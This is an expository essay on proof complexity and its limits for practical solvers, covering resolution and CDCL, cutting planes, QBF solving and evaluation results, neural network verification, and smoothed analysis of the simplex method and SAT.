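Practical solvers make decisions that are neither perfect nor completely random. *Limits of CDCL Learning via Merge Resolution* (2023) cites proofs that CDCL cannot match resolution on all formulas if it picks variables in a fixed order or by activity scores like Chaff's that are not periodically erased. Nobody knows whether CDCL with perfect decisions needs restarts to match resolution. According to *Towards a Complexity-theoretic Understanding of Restarts in SAT solvers* (2020), CDCL with perfect decisions but no restarts is strictly stronger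 than regular resolution, in which no path through the refutation resolves on the same variable twice.

### Finding a short refutation

No efficient rule for making a solver's decisions can match perfect decisions on every formula unless P = NP. In *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard*, Atserias and Müller (2019) proved that 3-SAT could be solved in polynomial time if an algorithm could find resolution refutations in time polynomial in the size of the formula plus the length of its shortest refutation.

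Their proof turns any 3-SAT formula F into a new formula G(F) of size r. If F is satisfiable, G(F) has a refutation of length less than r^c. If F is unsatisfiable, G(F) has no refutation of length 2^(r^(1/d)) or less. The constants c and d can be arbitrarily close to 1 and 2, so for r = 10,000 the two bounds are roughly 10,000 and 2^100 steps. One could therefore decide whether F is satisfiable by running the supposed algorithm on G(F) for polynomial time and checking whether it had found a refutation.

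The construction of G(F) starts from the statement "F has a resolution refutation of length s". If F is satisfiable, this statement is false and easy to refute. An assignment that satisfies F makes every clause of F true, and resolution preserves truth, so one can follow the supposed refutation line by line and find a true literal in each clause. This contradicts the fact that the last clause is empty. If F is unsatisfiable, refuting the statement means proving a lower bound on the length of F's refutations, which ought to be hard for resolution. Atserias and Müller could not prove that it is hard for the direct encoding, so they used a harder version of the statement.

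The width relation gives a search method that beats trying every assignment in some cases. The method derives all clauses of width up to 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, until it reaches the empty clause. For a 3-SAT formula with a refutation of length S, this takes n^(O(√(n log S))) steps. With 10,000 variables and S = 10^8, the exponent is about 500 if the hidden constant is 1.

### Stronger reasoning

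Haken's theorem applies only to resolution. Cutting planes, a proof system from integer programming, refutes the pigeonhole formula quickly because its statements are inequalities and can express counts. Treat true as 1 and false as 0, so that (a1 or a2) becomes a1 + a2 ≥ 1 and (not a1 or not b1) becomes a1 + b1 ≤ 1. Adding the three inequalities for hole 1 gives

2·a1 + 2·b1 + 2·c1 ≤ 3.

Dividing by 2 gives a1 + b1 + c1 ≤ 3/2. The left side is a whole number, so we can round the right side down to 1. The same steps work for hole 2, so the six variables add up to at most 2. But each of the three pigeons needs a hole, so the variables must also add up to at least 3, which is a contradiction. With n holes, the proof has size polynomial in n. Pseudo-Boolean solvers use ideas from this proof system.

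Tseitin formulas have cutting planes proofs of quasi-polynomial size, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. *On the Power and Limitations of Branch and Cut* (Fleming, Pitassi and colleagues, 2021) describes how Dadush and Tiwari found these proofs, refuting a long-held conjecture that the formulas were exponentially hard for cutting planes. Other formulas are provably hard for cutting planes, including those stating that a graph contains k vertices that are all connected to one another and that the same graph can be coloured with k − 1 colours.

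Solvers can also reason about parity directly. CryptoMiniSat finds exclusive-or equations in a formula and applies Gaussian elimination to them, so it solves Tseitin formulas efficiently. Beame and Sun's solver Xorcle goes further by learning clauses made up of parity equations. Its running time appeared to grow only polynomially on Tseitin formulas and on a version of the pigeonhole formula in which every hole must also contain exactly one pigeon. Parity is enough to refute that version, because the sum of the pigeon equations has the parity of n + 1 and the sum of the hole equations has the parity of n, which is a contradiction. Xorcle also solved more cryptographic formulas than any other solver in their tests, which did not cover general circuit or software verification.

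Symmetry-breaking clauses, like those that Satsuma adds, also help. In the example with three pigeons, the holes are interchangeable, so if there were a solution, there would be one with pigeon a in hole 1. With the clause (a1) added, unit propagation forces b and c into hole 2 and finds the contradiction without search.

Extended resolution allows a proof to define new variables. Stephen Cook used this in 1976 to give short proofs for the pigeonhole formula. In the example, define

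A = a1 or (a2 and c1), B = b1 or (b2 and c1).

Suppose there are three pigeons, a, b and c, and two holes. A new variable A is defined to be true if a is in hole 1, or if a is in hole 2 and c is in hole 1. B is defined the same way for pigeon b. The original clauses imply that A and B are both true and that they are not both true. This is the pigeonhole formula for two pigeons and one hole, so the definitions have removed one pigeon and one hole. Repeating the construction gives a polynomial-size refutation of the formula for any n.

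Nobody has proved a superpolynomial lower bound for extended resolution, which *Proof Complexity and SAT Solving* (Buss and Nordström, 2019) describes as closely related to DRAT, a common format for solvers' proofs. A DRAT proof may add a clause that does not follow from the formula if a simple check shows that adding it keeps a satisfiable formula satisfiable. Solvers can therefore use DRAT to record new definitions and many symmetry arguments. Resolution lower bounds still limit CDCL search, but they do not limit a solver that uses these extra steps.

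The extra strength also makes proofs harder to search for, because a solver must choose which of many possible definitions to introduce. Atserias and Müller recount Krajíček and Pudlák's theorem that, if the RSA encryption scheme is secure, no efficient algorithm always finds a nearly shortest proof in extended Frege. That system is as strong as extended resolution.

### If NP differs from coNP

In 1979, Cook and Reckhow defined proof systems broadly enough to include ones not yet invented. *A Few Words About the Proof Complexity* presents their definition, under which a proof system for unsatisfiability is any polynomial-time program that checks a formula together with a proposed proof. The program must accept some proof for every unsatisfiable formula and none for a satisfiable one.

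Some proof system has polynomial-size proofs for every unsatisfiable formula exactly when NP = coNP. If NP ≠ coNP, as most complexity theorists believe, then every proof system has infinitely many unsatisfiable formulas whose shortest proofs are superpolynomial in the size of the formula. A designer can add a rule that handles the pigeonhole formula or any other known obstacle, but the new system will still have hard formulas. NP ≠ coNP implies P ≠ NP, and it limits even a solver that makes perfect choices. P ≠ NP alone does not imply this limit, because every unsatisfiable formula could still have a short proof that is hard to find.

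Cook and Reckhow's programme aims to prove NP ≠ coNP by establishing lower bounds for stronger and stronger proof systems. De Rezende, Ghannane and colleagues (2026) call progress slow in *Superpolynomial Length Lower Bounds for Tree-Like Semantic Proof Systems with Bounded Line Size*. They proved new lower bounds for formulas stating that a random graph contains a large clique, a set of vertices all connected to one another. If each possible edge among n vertices is present with probability 1/2, the largest clique usually has only about 2 log n vertices. Yet tree-like cutting planes proofs need length n^(Ω(log n)) to rule out a clique of size n^(Ω(1)). Their method also covers systems that refute pigeonhole and Tseitin formulas quickly, so it does not depend on those formulas being hard.

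### The proofs behind network verifiers

Many neural network verifiers use branch and bound, which splits an undecided instance into cases and computes bounds for each. They usually split on an unstable neuron, a ReLU whose input can be either negative or positive within the region being verified. The ReLU is active in one case and inactive in the other. A run that proves a property therefore produces a tree of cases in which the bounds prove the property at every leaf. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a verifier that outputs such a tree, with a certificate at each leaf that no counterexample exists there.

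Such a tree may be much larger than necessary. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports reducing the size of proofs from the verifier Marabou by an order of magnitude on several benchmarks. Showing that the verifier must be slow would require showing that every valid tree is large.

Few papers prove lower bounds on proof size for neural network verification, and none appears to do so for branch and bound on ReLU splits. The closest results for networks concern bounding methods. For instance, *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that computing bounds for several neurons jointly requires splitting the input region into fewer pieces than computing them one neuron at a time.

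Much more is known about integer programming, in which some or all variables must be whole numbers. A verifier can state its problem this way by giving each unstable neuron a 0/1 variable that records whether it is active. Beame, Fleming and colleagues (2017), in *Stabbing Planes*, introduced a proof system that models branch and bound for integer programs. It chooses whole numbers a1, ..., an and b, and splits the problem into the cases

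a1·x1 + ... + an·xn ≤ b − 1 and a1·x1 + ... + an·xn ≥ b.

A stabbing planes proof splits a problem into cases using linear inequalities with integer coefficients, until no case has a solution, even in fractions. Splitting on one neuron's 0/1 variable is a special case. Fleming and colleagues proved that some unsatisfiable formulas require stabbing planes proofs of size at least 2^(n^ε), for a constant ε > 0, if the coefficients are at most quasi-polynomially large. *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Dey, Dubey and Molinaro, 2021) constructs packing, covering and travelling-salesman problems that need exponentially large trees even with these general splits. None of these hard problems was derived from a neural network.

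For the simplest verifiers, however, the results above imply a lower bound. These verifiers split one ReLU at a time, replace each unsplit ReLU with its standard linear relaxation (the smallest triangle that contains the function's graph over the neuron's original input range), and close a case when the resulting linear program has no solution. The bound uses Sälzer and Lange's encoding of a formula as a network, in which each input represents a variable and two ReLUs force it to be 0 or 1.

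Splitting either of an input's two ReLUs sets that input to 0 or 1, as a DPLL decision would. Splitting a clause's ReLU does not help, because one of the two cases is as hard as the original. If unit propagation on the formula with the values set so far finds no contradiction, every clause not yet satisfied has at least two undecided literals. Setting all undecided inputs to 1/2 then solves the linear program, because the literals in each of these clauses sum to at least 1. The verifier can therefore close a case only when unit propagation would also find a contradiction, so its tree can be turned into a tree-like resolution refutation that is at most polynomially larger. The verifier needs exponentially many cases on a network that encodes a Tseitin formula over an expander.

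Newer verifiers do more than build such trees. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) describes one that infers additional inequalities during the search. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) added clause learning and restarts. If the verifier finds that no counterexample has neurons 3 and 7 both active, it can learn the clause (not active3 or not active7) and reuse it elsewhere in the search. *PICID* (2025) extracts such clauses from proofs that a case contains no counterexample, and *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses them across related queries. The argument for simple trees does not cover these methods, because a learned clause can replace many repeated cases. It also relies on weights chosen to encode a formula, so it gives no lower bound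 for trained networks.

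## Why quantified Boolean formulas remain harder in practice

Both "true" and "false" answers can need long proofs for quantified Boolean formulas (QBFs), whereas in SAT only "unsatisfiable" answers can. Even the winning solver in the main track of the latest QBF evaluation failed on about half of the formulas.

### A game instead of an assignment

In a QBF, every variable has a quantifier, either ∃ ("there exists") or ∀ ("for all"), and the order of the quantifiers matters. One can read the formula as a game in which two players set the variables from left to right. The existential player sets the ∃ variables and tries to make the formula true. The universal player sets the ∀ variables and tries to make it false. The QBF is true exactly when the existential player can always win. For example, take

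∀a ∃x: (a or x) and (not a or not x)

In the QBF ∀a ∃x (a ∨ x) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬x), the universal player moves first by setting a. The existential player then sets x to the opposite value and wins, so the QBF is true. If the order is reversed to ∃x ∀a, the existential player must choose first. The universal player then sets a to the same value as x, which violates a clause, so this QBF is false. SAT is the special case in which the existential player sets every variable.

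The witness for a true QBF is therefore a strategy, which gives each ∃ variable a rule for computing its value from the earlier ∀ variables. In the example, the rule is x = not a. If n universal variables come before x, a table of x's values has 2^n rows. A circuit can be much smaller. For example, a formula with a hundred separate pairs like a and x needs only a hundred inverters.

Other games seem to have no small strategy. Suppose the universal player names an n-bit number greater than 1, and the existential player must reply with two smaller factors or a short proof that the number is prime. A correct reply always exists and can be checked quickly, so a true QBF of polynomial size can express this game. But a winning strategy must factor every composite n-bit number, and nobody knows a polynomial-size circuit that does so.

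One SAT call can check a proposed strategy circuit by searching for universal moves that defeat it. Therefore, if every true QBF had a polynomial-size strategy, PSPACE would undergo the same unlikely collapse as it would if every safe circuit had a short invariant.

### Searching with clauses and cubes

Quantified CDCL (QCDCL) extends the conflict-driven search of SAT solvers to this game. The solver usually decides variables in quantifier order, outermost first. After a conflict, it learns a clause by resolution and one extra rule, universal reduction, which drops a ∀ variable from a clause if no ∃ variable in the clause comes after it in that order. If all the other literals in the clause are false by the time this variable is set, the universal player will make its literal false too.

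When the solver satisfies all the clauses, the existential player has won only against the universal moves tried so far. The solver records this as a cube, a conjunction of literals under which the existential player wins. It drops an existential variable from the cube if no universal variable in the cube comes after it in the quantifier order, because the existential player can choose that value freely. An empty clause shows that the QBF is false, and an empty cube shows that it is true.

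In the ∀a ∃x formula above, setting a to true forces x to be false, which satisfies both clauses. The cube (a and not x) shrinks to (a), so the solver next tries setting a to false. This forces x to be true and gives the cube (not a). Resolving the two cubes gives the empty cube. In the ∃x ∀a formula, universal reduction shortens the two clauses to (x) and (not x), which resolve to the empty clause.

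### Expanding the universal variables

An alternative is to remove each ∀ variable by writing out both of its cases. The ∃ variables after it need a separate copy for each case, because their values may depend on it. The example becomes (x0) and (not x1), where x0 is the copy for a = 0 and x1 the copy for a = 1. The result is an ordinary SAT formula, but thirty universal variables at the front would produce about a billion copies of each ∃ variable that follows them.

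Counterexample-guided expansion adds copies only when it needs them. For a QBF of the form ∃X ∀Y: F(X, Y), where X and Y are groups of variables, it works as follows:

1. Ask a SAT solver for an X that satisfies F(X, Y) for every Y collected so far. If there is none, the QBF is false.
2. Ask a SAT solver for a Y that violates F with this X. If there is none, the QBF is true.
3. Add this Y to the collection and return to step 1.

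The number of rounds depends on which counterexamples the SAT solver returns. Let X and Y be 30-bit numbers, let F be X ≥ Y, and suppose the first X is 0. If the solver returns the largest number as its counterexample, the next X must equal that number and the loop ends. If the solver always returns X + 1 as its counterexample and then picks the smallest X allowed, the loop needs more than a billion counterexamples. For QBFs with more quantifiers, the solver RAReQS applies the loop recursively.

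### Parity

Search and expansion can differ exponentially on the same formula. Consider

∃x1 ... xn ∀z ∃t1 ... tn: t1 = x1, ti = t(i−1) ⊕ xi for i = 2, ..., n, and tn ≠ z.

The equations make tn the parity of the x's, which is 1 if an odd number of them are true. The universal player always wins by setting z to this parity, so the QBF is false. No other strategy guarantees a win.

Expansion refutes the formula quickly because removing z creates only two copies of the t's, one ending in tn = 1 and the other in tn = 0. Both copies start from the same x1 and follow the same equations, so a few resolution steps per position prove that they agree everywhere. The refutation's length is therefore proportional to n.

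Beyersdorff, Chew and Janota proved in 2015 that Q-resolution, the proof system consisting of resolution and universal reduction, needs exponentially many steps. One way to show this is to extract a strategy for z from the refutation. Universal reduction can drop z from a clause only if the clause contains no t, which leaves a clause over the x's alone. The universal player looks for the first such clause that the x's violate and sets z so that the dropped literal is false. A refutation with s steps thus gives a list of at most s rules of the form "if these x's have these values, set z to this value". The first matching rule applies, and the list must compute parity.

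A short list cannot compute parity. Call a rule long if it tests more than n/2 variables. There are only 2n literals, so some literal occurs in at least a quarter of the long rules, and setting it to false disables them. If s is below (4/3)^(n/4), repeating this at most n/4 times disables every long rule and leaves at least 3n/4 variables free. The first remaining rule tests at most n/2 of these. When that rule applies, flipping a free variable it doesn't test changes the parity but not the list's answer, so the list is wrong for one of the two inputs. For n = 1,000, the refutation therefore needs at least about 10^31 steps.

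This bound limits QCDCL solvers that learn only by Q-resolution. Some solvers also use long-distance resolution, which allows a clause to contain both z and "not z" under certain conditions and refutes the parity formula quickly. Expansion handles other formulas poorly. For example, if the existential player chooses n bits and the universal player wins only by matching them, every choice requires a different counterexample, so expansion needs 2^n copies.

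*The QBF Gallery 2026* (Peyrer and Pulina, 2026), the report on the latest evaluation, describes tests on scalable formulas, including a family with equality constraints of this type. RAReQS solved it up to n = 14. The QCDCL solver Qute, which learns variable dependencies during the search, solved every size tested, up to 70. CAQE, another solver that works by refining counterexamples, stopped at 15 on its own but reached 70 after the preprocessor Bloqqer simplified the formulas.

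### Evaluation results

The QBF Gallery's main track uses formulas made of clauses, and a second track accepts circuits. The table shows results from both tracks beside results from the most recent SAT Competition for which the number of formulas is known.

| Evaluation | Formulas | Time limit | Memory | Winner solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QBF 2026, clauses | 306 | 900 s | 8 GB | 154 (50%) |
| QBF 2026, circuits | 376 | 900 s | 8 GB | 222 (59%) |
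| SAT 2025, main track | 400 | 5,000 s | 30 GB | 327 (82%) |

Together, the qualified QBF solvers solved 188 of the clause formulas and 297 of the circuits, so a portfolio that always chose the best solver for each formula would do much better than any one solver. The formulas vary greatly in size. Connect Four formulas average about 2,000 variables and 9,000 clauses, while those that compare feature models (product configurations) average 428,000 variables and 618,000 clauses.

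The percentages do not measure how much harder QBF is than SAT, because SAT solvers had more than five times as long per formula. Extra memory would probably have made little difference to the QBF results, since the main-track scores hardly changed when the organisers raised the limit to 128 GB.

The organisers also chose the formulas differently. The QBF organisers removed new formulas that every solver had solved in a 300-second trial, and the QBF Gallery especially welcomed submissions of application formulas that had been hard in the past. The SAT Competition asks each team for 20 new formulas, at least half of which must take the solver MiniSat more than a minute but the team's own solver less than an hour. These rules affect how many of the formulas a good solver can solve.

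The QBF evaluation also checks answers less, and does not require a certificate for each one. On one Connect Four formula, 13 solver versions answered "true" and six answered "false". A certificate from the solver DepQBF showed that the formula was true, and the organisers disqualified the six. One of them had solved 166 formulas, 12 more than the eventual winner.

### Possible reasons for the gap

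Quantifier alternation, the switching between ∃ and ∀, is an obvious possible cause. It restricts the search, because a QCDCL solver that must decide the outer variables first cannot simply pick the most active variable, as a SAT solver does. But lifting this restriction is not enough to remove the difficulty. Qute solved 72 formulas in clause form in its standard version and only 37 when it could decide variables in any order.

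The number of alternations does not predict difficulty well either. In the 300-second trial, 9 of the 16 feature-model formulas in the final set remained unsolved by any solver, although each has only one alternation. Only 9 of 68 formulas about other games remained unsolved, and these 68 have between 10 and 72 alternations. This is partly because the feature-model formulas are more than ten times as large. Across the main track, however, Peyrer and Pulina found no strong correlation between difficulty and either size or number of alternations.

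The circuit formulas offer better evidence that alternation matters. *The QBF Gallery 2023* (Heisinger, Pulina and Seidl, 2026) lists 27 formulas with at most one alternation and an average of 3.8 million gates, and solvers settled all of them. The solvers settled none of ten other formulas that averaged only 20,000 gates but had at least 36 alternations.

Encoding may also destroy useful structure. Turning a circuit into clauses adds an ∃ variable for each gate, and the solver has to set these variables consistently before it can detect that the existential player has won. After translation to clauses, CAQE solved only 93 of the 376 circuit formulas, while the best circuit solver, cqesto, solved 239 with the same preprocessor. However, of the 20 feature-model problems submitted in both formats, solvers settled 11 as clauses but only 6 as circuits. The circuit version had far fewer variables,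 about 20,000 on average, so a more compact encoding does not guarantee an easier formula.

Preprocessing is more delicate than in SAT. Eliminating x from ∃x ∀a: (x or a) and (not x or not a), as a SAT preprocessor would, leaves only (a or not a), which is always true, although the original QBF is false. A QBF preprocessor therefore has to check the quantifier order first. Good preprocessing still helps considerably. Bloqqer solved 34 of the main-track formulas by itself and raised the number solved by one version of DepQBF from 140 to 166. But the number solved by at least one qualified solver rose only from 188 to 197, so existing preprocessors mostly help solvers with formulas that some other solver can already handle.

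The QBF community is also small. Four authors supplied all 518 new clause formulas in 2023, and only one team submitted a preprocessor. By comparison, Codel and colleagues count 26 sequential solvers in the 2025 SAT Competition. Practical QBF solvers appeared around 2000, at about the same time as Chaff, so a late start is not the explanation. Better SAT solvers also don't automatically lead to better QBF solvers. When developers put the modern SAT solver CaDiCaL inside three QBF solvers, the number of formulas solved without preprocessing went from 138 to 139 for DepQBF, from 220 to 222 for cqesto and from 186 to 185 for qfun. The bottleneck in these tools is therefore probably the quantifier reasoning around the SAT calls.

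More developers and better preprocessors would probably narrow the gap, but nobody has run the experiment that would separate these causes from alternation itself.

### Two PSPACE-complete problems

Model checking is PSPACE-complete too, yet the best model checkers solve most of the circuits in their main competition track. Each problem has a polynomial-time translation into the other. To write a reachability question as a QBF, let R_k(s, t) mean that a path of at most 2^k steps leads from state s to state t. Such a path exists if it has a midpoint m that splits it into two paths half as long:

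R_k(s, t) = ∃m ∀c ∃u, v: ((u, v) is (s, m) if c = 0 and (m, t) if c = 1) and R_(k−1)(u, v).

The universal player uses the bit c to choose which half to check, so both halves share one copy of the smaller formula. For the earlier 300-bit counter, which adds 2 at every step, 300 levels cover every possible path. Unrolling the circuit would take up to 2^300 copies. The formula needs only one copy and about 270,000 variables, but it has about 600 quantifier alternations.

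The invariant that IC3 finds for this counter, "the lowest bit is 0", also gives the universal player a short winning strategy in the QBF that encodes whether the counter can reach an odd number. The player chooses the first half if m is odd and the second half otherwise, so the chosen half always starts at an even number and ends at an odd one, and no single step can connect them. A QBF solver would have to find this strategy through 300 levels of quantifiers, while IC3 looks for an invariant by examining one step at a time.

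The ten unsolved circuit formulas described by Heisinger and colleagues also concern reachability. They encode whether one can turn any colouring of a graph into any other by recolouring one vertex at a time. Their many alternations probably come from a similar halving construction. Unlike a circuit with a nearby bug or a manageable invariant, a game such as Connect Four may have neither a quick win nor a compact strategy, because the winning player needs a reply to every sequence of moves. PSPACE-complete problems can include both kinds of instance, so PSPACE-completeness does not predict which ones a solver can handle.

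## Smoothed analysis and its limits

Some instances are hard only because someone has tuned their numbers to many decimal places. Smoothed analysis measures how much difficulty is left after small random noise changes every number in the instance. Spielman and Teng (2008), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, define the smoothed cost of an algorithm on instances with n numbers as

max over x of E[ T(x + σ·‖x‖·g) ].

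Here T is the running time, g is a list of n independent draws from the standard normal distribution, ‖x‖ measures how large the numbers in x are, and σ sets the size of the noise relative to them. An adversary chooses x to make the expected time as long as possible, but cannot choose the noise. The smoothed running time is polynomial if it is bounded by a polynomial in n and 1/σ. It becomes the worst-case running time as σ shrinks to 0, and an average-case running time when the noise is much larger than x.

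Suppose an algorithm receives one number and takes 2^n steps if the number is within 2^(−n) of 1/3, and n steps otherwise. Its worst-case running time is 2^n steps, but noise of size σ puts the input in the slow interval with probability at most about 0.8 × 2^(−n)/σ, so the long runs add less than 1/σ steps to the expected time. If the slow interval were a tenth of a unit wide, noise of size 0.001 would hardly help. In a short overview, also called *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, Spielman and Teng describe the smoothed running time as the highest peak in a plot of running times after slight blurring. The blurring flattens a narrow spike, as in the first example, but leaves a broad plateau, as in the second.

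### The simplex method

Spielman and Teng developed the idea to explain the simplex method, which solves linear programs. A linear program asks for the largest value of a linear expression, the objective, subject to linear inequalities. The points that satisfy the inequalities form a polyhedron, and the simplex method walks from corner to corner, improving the objective until no neighbouring corner is better. In practice the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. In 1972, however, Klee and Minty described a slightly squashed cube,

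0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and ε·x(j−1) ≤ xj ≤ 1 − ε·x(j−1) for j = 2, ..., d,

on which versions of the method take exponentially many steps to maximise xd.

The version that Spielman and Teng analysed uses two objectives, the real one and one for which the starting corner is best. Projecting the polyhedron onto the plane of these two objectives gives a polygon, its shadow. The method follows the edge of the shadow, so it takes no more steps than the shadow has corners. A polygon turns through 360 degrees in total, so one with 2^50 corners turns by an average of 3 × 10^(−13) degrees at each, which requires constraints that fit together very precisely. Noise in the constraints almost always destroys this precision, and the expected number of corners falls to a polynomial.

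The first bound was enormous. For n constraints and d variables it was about n^86 · d^55 · σ^(−30) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, reduced it to

O(σ^(−1/2) · d^(11/4) · log(n)^(7/4))

for small σ. At σ = 0.01, the factor that depends on the noise drops from 10^60 to 10. Their method picks one of the two objectives at random, so the adversary cannot line up the polyhedron with the plane of projection. They also constructed linear programs with very many constraints on which, even after noise, some corners are about σ^(−1/2) · d^(1/2) steps apart by the shortest route, up to a logarithmic factor. No simplex method can therefore have a much better dependence on σ.

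Spielman and Teng thought smoothed analysis would help explain why the simplex method works in practice, because most real data are noisy. In *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025), Bach, Black, Huiberts and colleagues object that the noise does not resemble anything in real linear programs. In most of these, fewer than 0.1% of the coefficients are non-zero, whereas Gaussian noise makes all of them non-zero. Adding noise only to the non-zero coefficients does not rule out exponentially long paths, at least when the method uses Bland's rule, which picks the first improving variable in a fixed order. Under this rule, the squashed cube has an exponentially long path for any values of ε between 0 and 1/2, even if they differ from one constraint to the next, so small noise starting from ε = 1/4 leaves that path intact.

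Real coefficients may also depend on one another. In the standard test problem PILOT4, one constraint has arbitrary-looking coefficients such as −15.79081 and −8.598819. Changing them independently by as little as 0.1% makes the original solution violate the constraint by 150% on average. Software manuals advise users to enter coefficients as precisely as possible, but smoothed analysis gives better guarantees for noisier ones.

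Bach and colleagues put the noise in the solver instead. The major simplex solvers already add small random amounts to the limits in the constraints, comparable to the error they tolerate in a solution (usually around 10^(−6)). Bach and colleagues proved that this noise keeps the expected number of steps polynomial if the linear program is well scaled, without changing any coefficient. This seems to me a better explanation, although the proof assumes exact arithmetic and the shadow method, which they chose partly to keep the mathematics manageable.

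### Which hard problems noise makes easy

Other algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time even in the worst case, so the simplex results concern one method and leave the difficulty of the problem unchanged. For an NP-hard problem, one can ask whether noise allows any algorithm to be fast. Beier and Vöcking studied this in 2006 for binary optimisation, where the task is to minimise

c1·x1 + c2·x2 + ... + cn·xn

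over some set S of allowed 0/1 vectors. An adversary chooses S and a probability distribution for each coefficient, but no distribution may have a density above φ. A large φ allows the adversary to fix the coefficients almost exactly, so φ plays the role of 1/σ.

*Pareto Optimal Solutions for Smoothed Analysts* (2010) credits a series of papers, from Beier and Vöcking to Röglin and Teng, with proving that noisy instances of a problem are solvable in expected polynomial time if and only if ordinary instances have a randomised pseudo-polynomial algorithm. On integer coefficients, the running time of a pseudo-polynomial algorithm is polynomial in the input size and the largest coefficient. This is weaker than polynomial time, because a 100-bit coefficient can be nearly 2^100.

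Röglin (2020) explains both directions in *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization*. If the coefficients are noisy, the best solution usually beats the second best by a clear margin. One can then round every coefficient to about log n bits without changing which solution is best. The rounded coefficients, written as integers, are only polynomially large, so the pseudo-polynomial algorithm is fast on them.

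The travelling salesman problem shows why the converse holds. It is NP-hard even if every distance is 1 or 2. With 1,000 cities, a tour has 1,000 legs, so adding a random amount below 0.0005 to every distance lengthens it by less than 0.5. Tours of different original length differ by at least 1, so the shortest noisy tour is also a shortest original tour. An algorithm that was fast on noisy distances would therefore solve the original problem quickly. This means noise cannot make the problem easy unless every problem in NP has a randomised algorithm that is always correct and takes expected polynomial time.

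The knapsack problem, by contrast, becomes easy. Each item has a weight and a value, and the goal is to find the most valuable selection within a weight limit. The Nemhauser–Ullmann algorithm considers the items one at a time and discards a selection if another is at least as light and at least as valuable, and strictly better in one respect. If item i has weight and value 2^i, the algorithm keeps all 2^n selections. If the weights are random with density at most φ, the expected number it keeps is O(n²φ), and it takes O(n³φ) steps on average.

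These theorems let the adversary choose S freely, and Röglin warns that instances in applications often have structure that such a model does not capture. He cites a study of German train connections, compared by travel time, fare and number of changes, that never found more than 8 undominated connections between two stations, far fewer than the smoothed bounds allow.

Expected running time also depends too heavily on the choice of computer. Suppose an algorithm takes 2^n steps with probability 2^(−n) and n steps otherwise, about n + 1 on average. On a computer that squares every running time, the average rises to more than 2^n, although a polynomial slowdown should not change whether an algorithm counts as efficient. Bläser and Manthey (2012), in *Smoothed Complexity Theory*, therefore average a small fixed power of the running time. They prove that this is equivalent to letting the algorithm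 give up on a fraction δ of the noisy copies of each instance, as long as its running time is polynomial in 1/δ, the size of the instance and the noise parameter. This definition suits a verifier with a time limit, which also gives up on some instances.

### Noise in Boolean formulas

Small noise changes a number only slightly, but removing a single "not" from a Boolean formula can change its meaning. To extend smoothed analysis to 3-SAT, Feige proposed in 2007 to keep the variables in every clause and negate each literal with a small probability ε.

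Even 1% noise of this kind badly damages a formula that encodes a circuit. The three clauses for an AND gate contain seven literals, so a gate stays unchanged with probability 0.99^7, or about 93%. In a circuit with 100,000 gates, roughly 7,000 would have at least one wrong clause, and the formula would no longer describe a circuit.

If there are enough clauses, the noise also makes almost all large formulas unsatisfiable, so a solver could answer "unsatisfiable" without reading the formula and almost always be right. For any fixed assignment, the noise makes a three-literal clause false with probability at least ε³. The averaging argument for random 3-SAT then shows that it is enough for m/n, the number of clauses per variable, to exceed ln 2/ε³, which is about 693,000 for ε = 0.01. *On smoothed k-CNF formulas and the Walksat algorithm* (Coja-Oghlan, Feige and colleagues, 2009) lowered the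 requirement to roughly 1/ε², or about 10,000, and showed that some formulas with slightly fewer clauses remain satisfiable.

Feige found a polynomial-time algorithm that almost always proves noisy 3-SAT formulas unsatisfiable when they have at least about n^1.5 clauses, where n is the number of variables. In *Algorithms and Certificates for Boolean CSP Refutation* (2021), Guruswami, Kothari and Manohar extended this result to longer clauses and strengthened it to a proof that every assignment violates a constant fraction of the clauses. Apart from logarithmic factors, their algorithm needs no more clauses than the best algorithms for completely random formulas.

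The method uses eigenvalues instead of resolution. With true written as 1 and false as −1, the number of satisfied clauses is 7m/8 plus one eighth of seven sums, each of m products of one, two or three variables with plus or minus signs. For products of two variables, the signs can be put into a matrix A so that twice the sum equals xᵀAx, which is at most n times A's largest eigenvalue in absolute value. If the signs are random and the variables occur about equally often, this eigenvalue is around √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. With 100 clauses per variable, the sum is at most about m/10 for all 2^n assignments at once. If all seven sums were this small, no assignment could satisfy more than about 96% of the clauses. Products of three variables need more elaborate matrices, and they are the reason for the n^1.5. The signs are fully random only if every literal is flipped with probability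 1/2, but Guruswami and colleagues reduce the case of 1% noise to this one.

Researchers studying smoothed k-SAT conclude that the hard formulas are "islands of pathology" surrounded by easy ones, but this holds only for formulas with very many clauses, around n^1.5 for n variables. With a million variables, that is a billion clauses, or a thousand per variable, while a circuit formula has about three per variable. *New Spectral Algorithms for Refuting Smoothed k-SAT*, a survey of this work, acknowledges that it has not yet influenced practical SAT solving.

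### Noise in the weights of a network

Neural networks are a more natural subject for smoothed analysis because their weights are real numbers. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, July 2026) gives a proof that noise does not make verification easy in general, even though the networks used to prove that verification is NP-hard have carefully chosen weights. The paper is a single-author technical report, and Soltanalian acknowledges substantial use of language models in exploring the proof and drafting the text, so it deserves more caution than an established result. The main steps are simple enough to check by hand.

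The proof turns a 3-SAT formula with m clauses into a network with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. If a, b and c are the values of a clause's three literals, with "not x" again written as 1 − x, the clause contributes

(2/3)·[max(0, a − 1/2) + max(0, b − 1/2) + max(0, c − 1/2)] − max(0, (a + b + c − 1)/3)

to the output. Suppose every input is 0 or 1 and t of the three literals are true. If t is at least 1, the contribution is t/3 − (t − 1)/3 = 1/3. If t is 0, it is 0. An assignment that violates v clauses therefore gives an output of (m − v)/3.

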